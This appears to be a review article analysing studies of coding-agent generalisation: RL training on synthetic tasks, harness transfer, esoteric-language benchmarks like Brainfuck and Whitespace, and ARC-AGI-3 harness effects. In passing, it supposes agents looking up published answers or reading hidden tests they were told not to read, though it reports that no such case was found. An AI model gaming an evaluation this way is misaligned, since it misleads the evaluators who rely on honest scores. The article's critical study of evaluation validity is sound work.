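A solution that passes 3 of 12 requested checks gets a reward of 0.25, but one that breaks even a single existing test gets 0, even if it passes all 12. Partial credit matters because the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If rewards were pass-or-fail and each attempt had a 10% chance of complete success, all eight would get the same result about 43% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

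Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks before and after training. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Marathon requires agents to build complete systems, which can take an agent hours.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) | Released after the training tasks were collected | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | No | Similar to training |
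| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | Yes | Similar to training |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | No | New |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | Yes | Similar to training |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | Yes | Similar to training |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | Yes | New |

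Several intervals include zero, so Mehta and colleagues also pooled the results from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon, the three independent sets of tasks newer than the training data. They left out Terminal-Bench 3 because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of it. The pooled improvement has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that if training had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in 1,000.

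This is good evidence that the trained model is better at these benchmarks than the original. Memorized solutions probably don't explain the improvement, since both versions share the same earlier training and the new tasks don't overlap with the benchmarks. However, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 allow internet access, so published answers could still have helped if training also made the model more likely to look for them.

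The result is weaker evidence about the training method because it comes from a single training run. Most of the scores also come from one attempt per task. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5%, below the public score of 31.0% in the same harness. They used the public score in their main result, which makes the reported gain smaller.

All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and supplied the 1,700 tasks from its own collections. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks improve a model. To reduce the risk of a flattering result, the researchers chose the final version of the model in advance, tuned no settings on the benchmarks and report that they evaluated no others.

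### How different the test tasks were

Mehta and colleagues checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task or was derived from one. But the repository tasks in the training data follow SWE-bench's format, and the command-line tasks follow Terminal-Bench's. The researchers classify SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as using the same formats as the training data. DeepSWE tasks require larger features, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average, and Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 have harder tasks in seven fields. SWE-Marathon is the furthest from the training data because no training task was nearly as long.

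Mehta and colleagues argue that the gains are not limited to the benchmarks closest to the training data. The smallest gain in points was indeed on SWE-Bench Pro, but points are hard to compare when the starting scores differ so much. As a share of the tasks the original model failed, the gain was largest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 45%, which has the same format as the training tasks, and only 12% on SWE-Bench Pro. Practice may not fix some of the remaining failures on SWE-Bench Pro, because some of its tests require details missing from the instructions.

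To see what the model had learned, the researchers compared its work before and after training on the same tasks. One task in FastAPI, a framework for web services, listed 20 requirements. The original model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of the feature's 137 tests. The trained model put the functions where the instructions said and passed all 137. Near misses like the original model's were common. Its median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

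Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work", including checking every requirement and protecting existing behavior. But all the examples come from tasks the model failed before training and passed afterward, so they can't show how often the trained model still misses a requirement.

The benchmarks reward these habits much as the training did, because both pair precise instructions with hidden checks. In training, the model lost only part of its reward for missing a requirement, but on a benchmark the agent can fail the whole task. The results are weaker evidence of how agents handle unclear requirements, where they might have to ask what the user wants or choose between several reasonable designs. A better test of how far these habits carry over would include such work, graded by the people who requested it.

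### Changing the harness

Two of the six benchmarks used harnesses that Kimi had not encountered in this training: Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Code for SWE-Marathon. Both scores rose by more than 14 points, but neither result isolates the effect of training very well. Another organization, Artificial Analysis, produced the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, so some of the gain could come from differences in how the two groups ran the test. The SWE-Marathon gain reflects only four more solved tasks, an increase from one to five.

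Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested whether training in some harnesses carries over to a new one. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, then trained it further with two versions of reinforcement learning that compared rewards differently, using saved attempts from four harnesses. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses and in a fifth left out of training. Reinforcement learning raised the average score in the four familiar harnesses by 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on the version. In the new harness, the changes were −0.03 and 0.13 points. None of these differences from the fine-tuned model was statistically significant.

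The study doesn't contradict Mehta and colleagues, because the small model learned so little in the familiar harnesses that it had almost nothing to carry over. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports larger gains, of 5.8 to 9.4 points, for a bigger Qwen model in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode. But the model was trained in those same harnesses, so the result doesn't test transfer to a new one.

In Le and colleagues' results, the harness affected a weak model's score far more than training did. The model's average score ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The harness also had much more influence than training on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests.

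Developers can also fit the harness to a benchmark. *TransHarness* (2026) describes one system that used the same Terminal-Bench 2 tasks to search for better harnesses and to evaluate them. The model does not change, but the harness benefits from having been tuned on the test tasks. On held-out tasks from another benchmark, an automatically improved harness still did worse than OpenCode with the same model.

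### Training without the tasks in the test

Practice at fixing bugs can make a model worse at other programming work. Xie and colleagues cite a finding from *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) that agents trained on issue fixing don't transfer reliably to writing tests or building libraries. That paper concludes that improvement on SWE-bench alone is not enough. Hybrid-Gym therefore uses training tasks that involve none of the three kinds of work in its tests.

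They began by examining what agents do during successful runs. About 68% of the actions involved reasoning, exploring the repository or writing code, and agents used similar commands for all three kinds of work. The researchers turned these shared steps into four training tasks:

- Find the function that matches a short description and add a comment there. A repository contained 2,925 functions on average.
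- Find the code responsible for a reported issue and leave a comment with a plan for fixing it.
- Find every function or class that a given function calls directly and mark each one with a comment.
- Rewrite a function after its contents have been removed.

The first three can be graded without tests, and the fourth needs only a small script, so the researchers didn't have to do the slow work of making each repository run. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate 4,470 successful runs, which two Claude models and a larger Qwen model had produced in 762 repositories. They then tested it on SWT-Bench, which measures how well a model writes tests, and on Commit-0, which measures how well it builds libraries.

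| Training set | Issue fixing: SWE-bench Verified | Writing tests: SWT-Bench Verified | Building libraries: Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (issue fixing only) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym (issue fixing only) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (issue fixing only) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Hybrid-Gym raised the three scores by 25.4, 7.9 and 5.1 points. The issue-fixing datasets also helped somewhat with building libraries, but two of them cut the model's score for writing tests by more than half. Someone who compared these models only on SWE-bench Verified would choose SWE-smith, although Hybrid-Gym did better at both building libraries and writing tests.

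The gains show transfer to new kinds of work, but part of what the model learned was probably how to operate the harness. Training on Hybrid-Gym reduced the share of SWE-bench runs in which it repeated the same action three times in a row from 29% to 2%. A stronger model would already know how to operate the harness and might gain much less.

Xie and colleagues also found that apparently minor features of the training data matter. When they asked for the location and plan in a message instead of a comment in the code, most of the benefit for issue fixing disappeared. Training on runs by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, made the model stop calling tools altogether. Joining the two into a single turn solved the problem. So the test tasks had new goals, but the agent still had to use the same tools and deliver its work as changes to code.

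Knowledge of the test repositories mattered less. Training on 500 runs from 500 different repositories worked better than training on 500 runs from seven, and training on the 12 repositories in SWE-bench gave no advantage on its tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder had probably already learned a good deal about these popular projects from its general training, so a few hundred more examples may have added little. That would be consistent with the finding that agents do worse when familiar repositories are disguised. Xie and colleagues tested for an advantage on only 50 relatively easy tasks, so their result doesn't rule out a small one.

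Hybrid-Gym tests new kinds of work in a familiar harness. Most of the benchmarks in Mehta and colleagues' study test harder versions of familiar work. The exception, SWE-Marathon, combines a new harness with much larger projects, but four additional successes in 20 tasks are too few to show how much of the training carried over.

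## Programming languages rarely seen in training

Hybrid-Gym gave models new kinds of programming work in a familiar language. Researchers can also test models on easy tasks in an unfamiliar language. Any current model can add two numbers in one line of Python, so if it fails to add them in a language it has hardly seen, the arithmetic isn't the reason. The weakness of this design is that a rare language may also be hard to program in.

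*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) reports an early test in which models attempted simple printing and sorting tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. When given worked examples, models could print two-letter words in one of the languages 70% to 90% of the time.

### Four strange languages

Esoteric programming languages are ones that people designed as jokes, puzzles or experiments. Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has eight commands of one character each. Its memory is a long row of cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. It has no variables or functions, and no command that reads or prints a whole number. This program tries to add two numbers:

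`,>,[<+>-]<.`

- The first `,` reads one character and stores its numeric code in the first cell.
- `>` moves the pointer one cell to the right, and the second `,` reads the next character there.
- `[<+>-]` is a loop that runs until the second cell reaches zero. Each pass adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second.
- `<.` returns to the first cell and prints the character whose code is now in it.

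*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gives an example of a model's failed first attempt at one of its problems. If the input is `5 7`, the program prints `U`, because it adds the character codes for "5" (53) and the space after it (32) and prints the character with code 85. A correct program has to read each number digit by digit, handle minus signs and turn the result back into digits.

Befunge-98 code is a two-dimensional grid in which arrows set the direction of execution to left, right, up or down. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program reads like a play whose characters are variables. In Shakespeare, a noun such as "cat" is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4. Unlike Brainfuck, these three languages have commands for reading and printing whole numbers.

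### Answers without tools

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty, from repeating a line of text to sorting numbers and finding the longest rising sequence in a list. They asked five models to solve each problem in these four languages and in Unlambda, which has no variables and builds everything from a few basic functions. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

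The models received documentation for the language but no tools. The researchers tried five prompting methods. One gave only the documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results.

In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. In the five esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 by solving nine problems with the help of revisions. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any of these languages.

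Adding solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra conclude that such examples can't make up for missing training. They state that the examples reveal no solutions to the test problems, but their appendix lists three of the 80 problems as the examples for each language. If the list is right, a model could have scored 3.75% by copying the solutions, yet the models scored 0% in Whitespace.

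Some of the failures behind that zero may come from the test's interpreter (the program that runs the code) or from the way the software handled the models' replies. Sharma and Chopra say the models failed because they kept adding visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. But their own description of Whitespace says that interpreters ignore visible characters, so a stray word would do harm only through the spaces and line breaks around it.

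Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to scarce training data. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace, 86 as Befunge, 25 as Unlambda and 11 as Shakespeare. The results don't follow this order. Models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has more repositories.

The Python scores show that the problems are algorithmically easy, but the solutions could still be hard to write in Brainfuck, even for someone who knows it well. One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using the same documentation, which proves that those problems are solvable. However, the researcher could run each draft in an interpreter, while the models in the simplest condition could not. Sharma and Chopra accept that separating the effect of scarce training data from the effect of a language's difficulty would require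 an invented language whose presence in the training data researchers could control.

### The same problems with tools

Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six coding agents but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session. It could edit files, use a shell and run programs on its own inputs without limit. Its files remained available between problems. It had three submissions per problem, and after each one it saw how many of the six tests had passed, but not the tests themselves. The prompt contained a short guide to the language but no advice on strategy.

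| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (medium effort) | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
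| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The gap between the best and worst of these agents is 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 beats two of the others on SWE-bench Verified but comes last in the esoteric languages. That last-place result may belong to another model, since the appendix gives the model identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`.

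Sharma and colleagues conclude that familiar benchmarks hide differences in ability. The agents clearly differ, but the 88.4-point gap between them probably exaggerates how much, because the 80 problems partly test the same skill repeatedly. An agent that works out how to read and print numbers in Brainfuck can reuse that code on dozens of later problems, while an agent that never works this out fails nearly all of them.

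This also affects the published margins of error, which assume that the 80 results are independent. Sharma and colleagues call these margins conservative, but linked results make the true uncertainty larger. Their repeat sessions are better evidence that the scores are stable. They ran every agent three times in each language, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

### Why the two studies are not like for like

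Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting. In the four languages they shared, it solved 16 of 320 problems without tools, counting only its best prompting method in each language, and 319 as an agent.

| Language | GPT-5.4 without tools (best method) | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

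Tools are not the only difference between these columns:

- Without tools, the model wrote every symbol of the program in its reply, which could be at most 32,000 tokens long. An agent could have another program write the symbols to a file.
- The models without tools treated each problem separately. The agents kept code and notes from earlier problems.
- The agents could test a program as often as they wanted before submitting it. The other models had five revisions at most, and none with two of the five methods.
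- In one respect, the agents had less help. When a model without tools revised its program, it saw the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests.
- The guides to the languages differed. Sharma and Chopra print a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72." The agents' guide lists exactly that line as invalid.

The comparison is still informative, because 11.2% is a poor measure of what GPT-5.4 can do in such languages under any plausible mix of these changes. A score without tools is a poor guide to how an agent will perform. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 similarly depend heavily on the harness. But the comparison alone doesn't show which changes mattered.

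### A program that writes the program

In the logs, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program, called a generator, to produce Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code rather than writing that code themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 bytes. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers. Its tests include −50 plus −25, and 999 plus 1, so a solution has to handle negative numbers and values too large for a single cell. Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then proceeded as follows:

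1. It wrote a Python class that keeps track of the pointer. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the next step needs cell 5, the class outputs `>>>`.
2. It added functions for common operations, such as clearing a cell, copying a value and running some code only if a cell isn't zero. Each function outputs the Brainfuck commands for its operation.
3. It reserved groups of cells for numbers, with one cell for each decimal digit and one for the sign. This removes the limit of 255.
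4. It described the addition in terms of these functions and ran the Python program, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck.
5. It submitted the result, which passed all six tests, and kept the Python file for later problems.

On the next problem, multiplication, the agent used generated code from its first submission. When a generated program fails a test, the agent can correct the Python and regenerate it. If it wrote the program by hand, it would have to find the error among thousands of nearly identical symbols, where one extra `>` sends every later command to the wrong cell.

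The appendix also gives a slightly different account. In excerpts from a session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 starts writing a generator as soon as it reads the fourth problem. The first generated program passes only two of the six tests because it can't handle large or negative numbers. The second, again 24,500 bytes long, passes. Two separate sessions would rarely produce programs of the same length, so both accounts may describe the same session. In that case, the first failure also came from a generator, and the second program passed because it stored numbers in a better way.

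Agents also used generators in Whitespace. Opus 4.6 built one before attempting the first problem. Ordinary text editors tend to corrupt invisible code, according to an appendix. The use of generators probably explains much of the jump from 0% in that language, because a Python program can write exact sequences of tabs and spaces that may be hard for a model to produce in a reply.

### Taking the generator away

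To test whether generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues forbade them for the two strongest agents. On Brainfuck, they also compared three languages for writing the generator:

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Opus 4.6, solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4, solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
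| By hand | 27 | 29 |

The generator's language made little difference, except that Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse in Rust. Python therefore has no special role, and any familiar general-purpose language will probably work.

The drop to 27 and 29 is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues write that they changed nothing else, but to enforce the ban they also took away the agents' shell. Without it, an agent can't use a script to try a program on 50 inputs or check whether its brackets match. This may account for some of the lost solutions, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of generators alone. Still, the missing shell is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 79 to 29, given how long and repetitive the generated programs are.

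When GPT-5.4 worked as an agent and wrote Brainfuck by hand, without generators, it solved 29 problems, compared with 5 in the earlier study. Working in a session with files and feedback evidently helped it a good deal.

### Advice or working code

Weaker agents might fail because they never think of using a generator, or because they can't build one that works. Sharma and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by giving three agents two kinds of help. The first was written advice, based on Opus 4.6's session, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, and test zero, negative and very large values. The second added a folder of working code from the strong agents, without solutions to any of the problems.

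| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped any of the agents, but with a folder of code, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus 4.6 had solved unaided. The folder contained functions for storing, calculating and printing decimal numbers, which is the part that most often goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents could follow the strategy but couldn't write the code it required, which fits the Brainfuck results well.

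The same explanation doesn't fit Befunge-98. The folder's only code for that language was a simulator, which could check finished programs but not generate them. The agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter, so it is unclear why GPT-5.4 mini went from 15 solved problems to 64. Perhaps it learned the exact rules from the simulator's code, or the simulator was easier to call from its own scripts.

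The helper code works much like practice on similar tasks. It contains the hardest component that many answers share, though not the answers themselves.

### More attempts and more text

Sharma and colleagues also limited how often agents could run the interpreter on each problem, to 3, 5, 15 or 30 times. As the limit rose, Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 stayed close to its minimum of four problems at every limit. The limit may not have constrained every agent equally, because an agent with a shell can write its own interpreter. The simulator in the helper folder came from one of Opus 4.6's sessions.

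Opus 4.6, the best agent, solved all of the first 20 problems in each language with fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.6, and about half as many in Befunge-98. Once it had a working generator, each further problem took few tokens.

The choice of harness made little difference to the strongest agents' scores. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 repeated the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems in OpenCode, a third-party harness, each solved one or two fewer than before.

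### Adaptation or conversion

Sharma and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that strong agents can adapt to an unfamiliar language during a session. A more skeptical reading is that the agents avoid the unfamiliar language. They turn the task into a Python task, and every model in the earlier study's Python results could solve at least 79 of the 80 problems. The strategy may not be new to them, since hobbyists have long written compilers that produce Brainfuck.

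The skeptical reading accurately describes what the agents do on most problems, but it undervalues the first step, which is building a generator. To do this, an agent has to learn what each command does and find out why its output fails. Human programmers also build tools such as compilers to handle awkward machines, and few people would call that evasion. The results for advice and helper code support this view, because agents that knew the plan still failed when they had to build the tools themselves.

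The two readings lead to different predictions about other work. Conversion needs a complete description of the rules, an interpreter that reveals mistakes, and freedom to produce the code by any means. Sharma and colleagues' agents had all three, and they started every problem from an empty file. An engineer who has to repair an existing program in an obscure language needs to read that language, and a generator helps little with that. For that work, the scores of 27 and 29 are probably a better guide than 64 and 79, although they too come from writing new programs.

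### How unfamiliar the languages were

All four languages have been public for more than 20 years. Sharma and colleagues claim only that they are rare, and say they can't rule out exposure in training. In a public code collection, they found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Befunge-98 or Whitespace file per million, and one Shakespeare file per 10 million. GitHub tags suggest that Brainfuck is much less rare, with one repository for every 340 tagged as Python. Brainfuck also has only eight commands, so a model doesn't need many examples to learn it.

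The problems are standard exercises, and some solutions, such as "Hello World" in Brainfuck, have certainly been online for years. But memorized answers are unlikely to explain most of the results, because GPT-5.4 could solve almost none of the problems without tools, even though its training was the same.

Agents could also have looked up tests or solutions during the evaluation. Sharma and colleagues call the tests hidden and private, but they loaded them from the dataset that Sharma and Chopra had published, and some solutions are public too. The researchers isolated each agent's files and told agents not to read the tests, but they don't mention blocking network access. They report no case of an agent looking up a test or a solution. The failed attempts and growing libraries in the strongest agents' logs suggest that those agents worked out their solutions themselves.

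Sharma and Chopra argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. That argument weakens once a benchmark uses the languages to measure progress. Sharma and Chopra planned to refresh the benchmark every six months from November 1, 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems each time and possibly another language.

### Company languages and invented ones

Languages that companies use internally offer a more practical test. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) contains 100 real tasks in AgentScript, a language from the software company Salesforce for defining customer-service chatbots and similar agents. The best of five models solved only 25.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. None of the models could write a complete AgentScript program from scratch.

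Letting the model repeatedly compile its code and correct the errors roughly doubled its partial credit, but even the best setup with tools scored below 17% on programs written from scratch. Tools helped far less with AgentScript than with Brainfuck. This may be because a Brainfuck problem has a simple goal and a difficult notation, whereas an AgentScript task also requires knowledge of the Salesforce platform's requirements, which a generator can't supply.

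The form of the documentation also mattered. The same guidance produced a score of 28% when provided as plain text and 14% as a plugin. *AgentScript-Eval* concludes that the wording of guidance matters more than its packaging, but this comparison changes only the packaging.

Other studies suggest that documentation alone is often not enough. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested models on recently released libraries that they were unlikely to know. The models frequently misused the functions they needed, even when the prompt contained the exact specifications. Extra training on synthetic examples for each library improved the results substantially. *DSL-Bench* (2026) compared 18 specialized languages and found that models often wrote valid code that didn't do the task. Scores varied more between languages than between models, so results in one rare language are a poor guide to results in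 another.

Agents do better when they can explore an unfamiliar language. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned Cangjie, a new general-purpose language, during the session by reading documentation and running code. It outperformed both a model with extra training and one that received relevant passages automatically. However, the tasks were basic and self-contained. The method also depends on good documentation and informative error messages, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' study.

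Test results can't easily show that a language was missing from training. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined FORM, a language for symbolic mathematics. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on two of the three test sets, but GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks on the third, which was graded against a rubric. The paper explains that these tasks were closer to general symbolic programming, but a model with no knowledge of FORM should have struggled there too.

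Invented rules avoid this uncertainty. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) introduced two ways to alter a small C-like language. One exchanges the meanings of familiar symbols, so `+` might mean subtraction. The other replaces the symbols with characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. In both cases, the model receives the complete new rules.

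*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) used these alterations to test whether models could predict the number a program returns when it finishes. On programs written by people, accuracy fell by a median of 19 points with exchanged meanings and 32 points with unknown symbols. With the unknown symbols, Ministral 3 14B fell from 90% to 32%, while DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost only about 2 points. As the disguised repositories also suggested, models evidently rely on familiar notation, but some can follow new rules almost as well as old ones. The models tested were fairly small and had to predict the results without running any code.

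*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing models on a new language. Its software generates a grammar and can replace every keyword with a random string such as `v_xkqm`, so the model has to rely on the rules in the prompt. The test measures how well models interpret a grammar and doesn't give them an interpreter or a workspace.

None of these experiments tests a coding agent, with its tools, on an invented language. Sharma and colleagues list such a test as future work. It would show whether GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores depend on exposure to Brainfuck and the other three languages during training, because the agent would have the same tools but no prior exposure to the invented language.

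## Unfamiliar software and environments with unstated rules

The agents that solved problems in Brainfuck had a guide to its rules, but in practical work an agent often has to find out how a system behaves by using it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, tests little besides this ability, because the player gets no instructions and doesn't know what counts as winning.

### Games without instructions

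In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors at each turn, or several grids in a row if something is moving. It replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the model acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player sees only colored cells.

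The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It uses the fully private games for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different mechanics.

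ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Every game is therefore solvable at first sight, but a typical person would not solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the public game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

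The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among those who completed it, and *a* is the model's number of actions, then:

**level score = (*h* / *a*)², with *h* / *a* capped at 1.15**

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 25%. A model that takes 100 actions gets 4%, and the official test stops it there. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15.

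Squaring the ratio makes progress look abrupt. If a model first completes a level in three times as many actions as a human, and later in the same number, its score on that level rises from 11% to 100%.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.50%. It would have scored about the same by completing only the first of five levels, at human speed, in four of the 55 semi-private games.

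| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores up to September come from ARC Prize, including *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this can't be the Standard score if that was 81.2%.

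### One model, two scores

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies, but the harness discards its hidden reasoning after each action. According to OpenAI, the harness also deletes the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and, like Codex, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off.

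OpenAI tested these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol before ARC Prize introduced the Adapter. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that the settings match how it trains and deploys its models. If so, the Standard harness tests the model on a new game and an unfamiliar way of working at the same time.

The Adapter is closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize measured the human baseline, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves. The Standard harness also measures how well a model decides what to write down before it forgets everything else. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the only fair way to compare companies, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games by keeping its own notes.

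The Adapter's handling of long conversations may matter more than its preservation of hidden reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra had no hidden reasoning to preserve, but it still scored 96.7% in the Adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. Most of that gain probably came from the way the Adapter handles long conversations. In the Standard harness, the model also did worse at low effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning.

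The choice of harness changes which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and apparently trails it by two in the Adapter. A model's ability at unfamiliar games therefore depends on which memory the tester counts as part of the model.

Comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in two months, and better memory tools can't explain it. Comparisons with the earliest scores are slightly less reliable, because ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions that it reworded the default prompt to invite models to carry context forward.

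### Adaptation to new games or practice on similar ones

ARC Prize believes that models had in effect practiced for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color for each number even though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colors. A company could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. Repeating this might yield millions of examples.

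The same could happen with games. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and aims to report only "systems that have not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3". It has no obvious way to enforce that rule for models whose training data is secret. OpenAI explains in its July post that its models train with their reasoning retained, but it does not say whether they train on similar games. ARC Prize, in its post on Astra, calls the results "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not discuss training data either.

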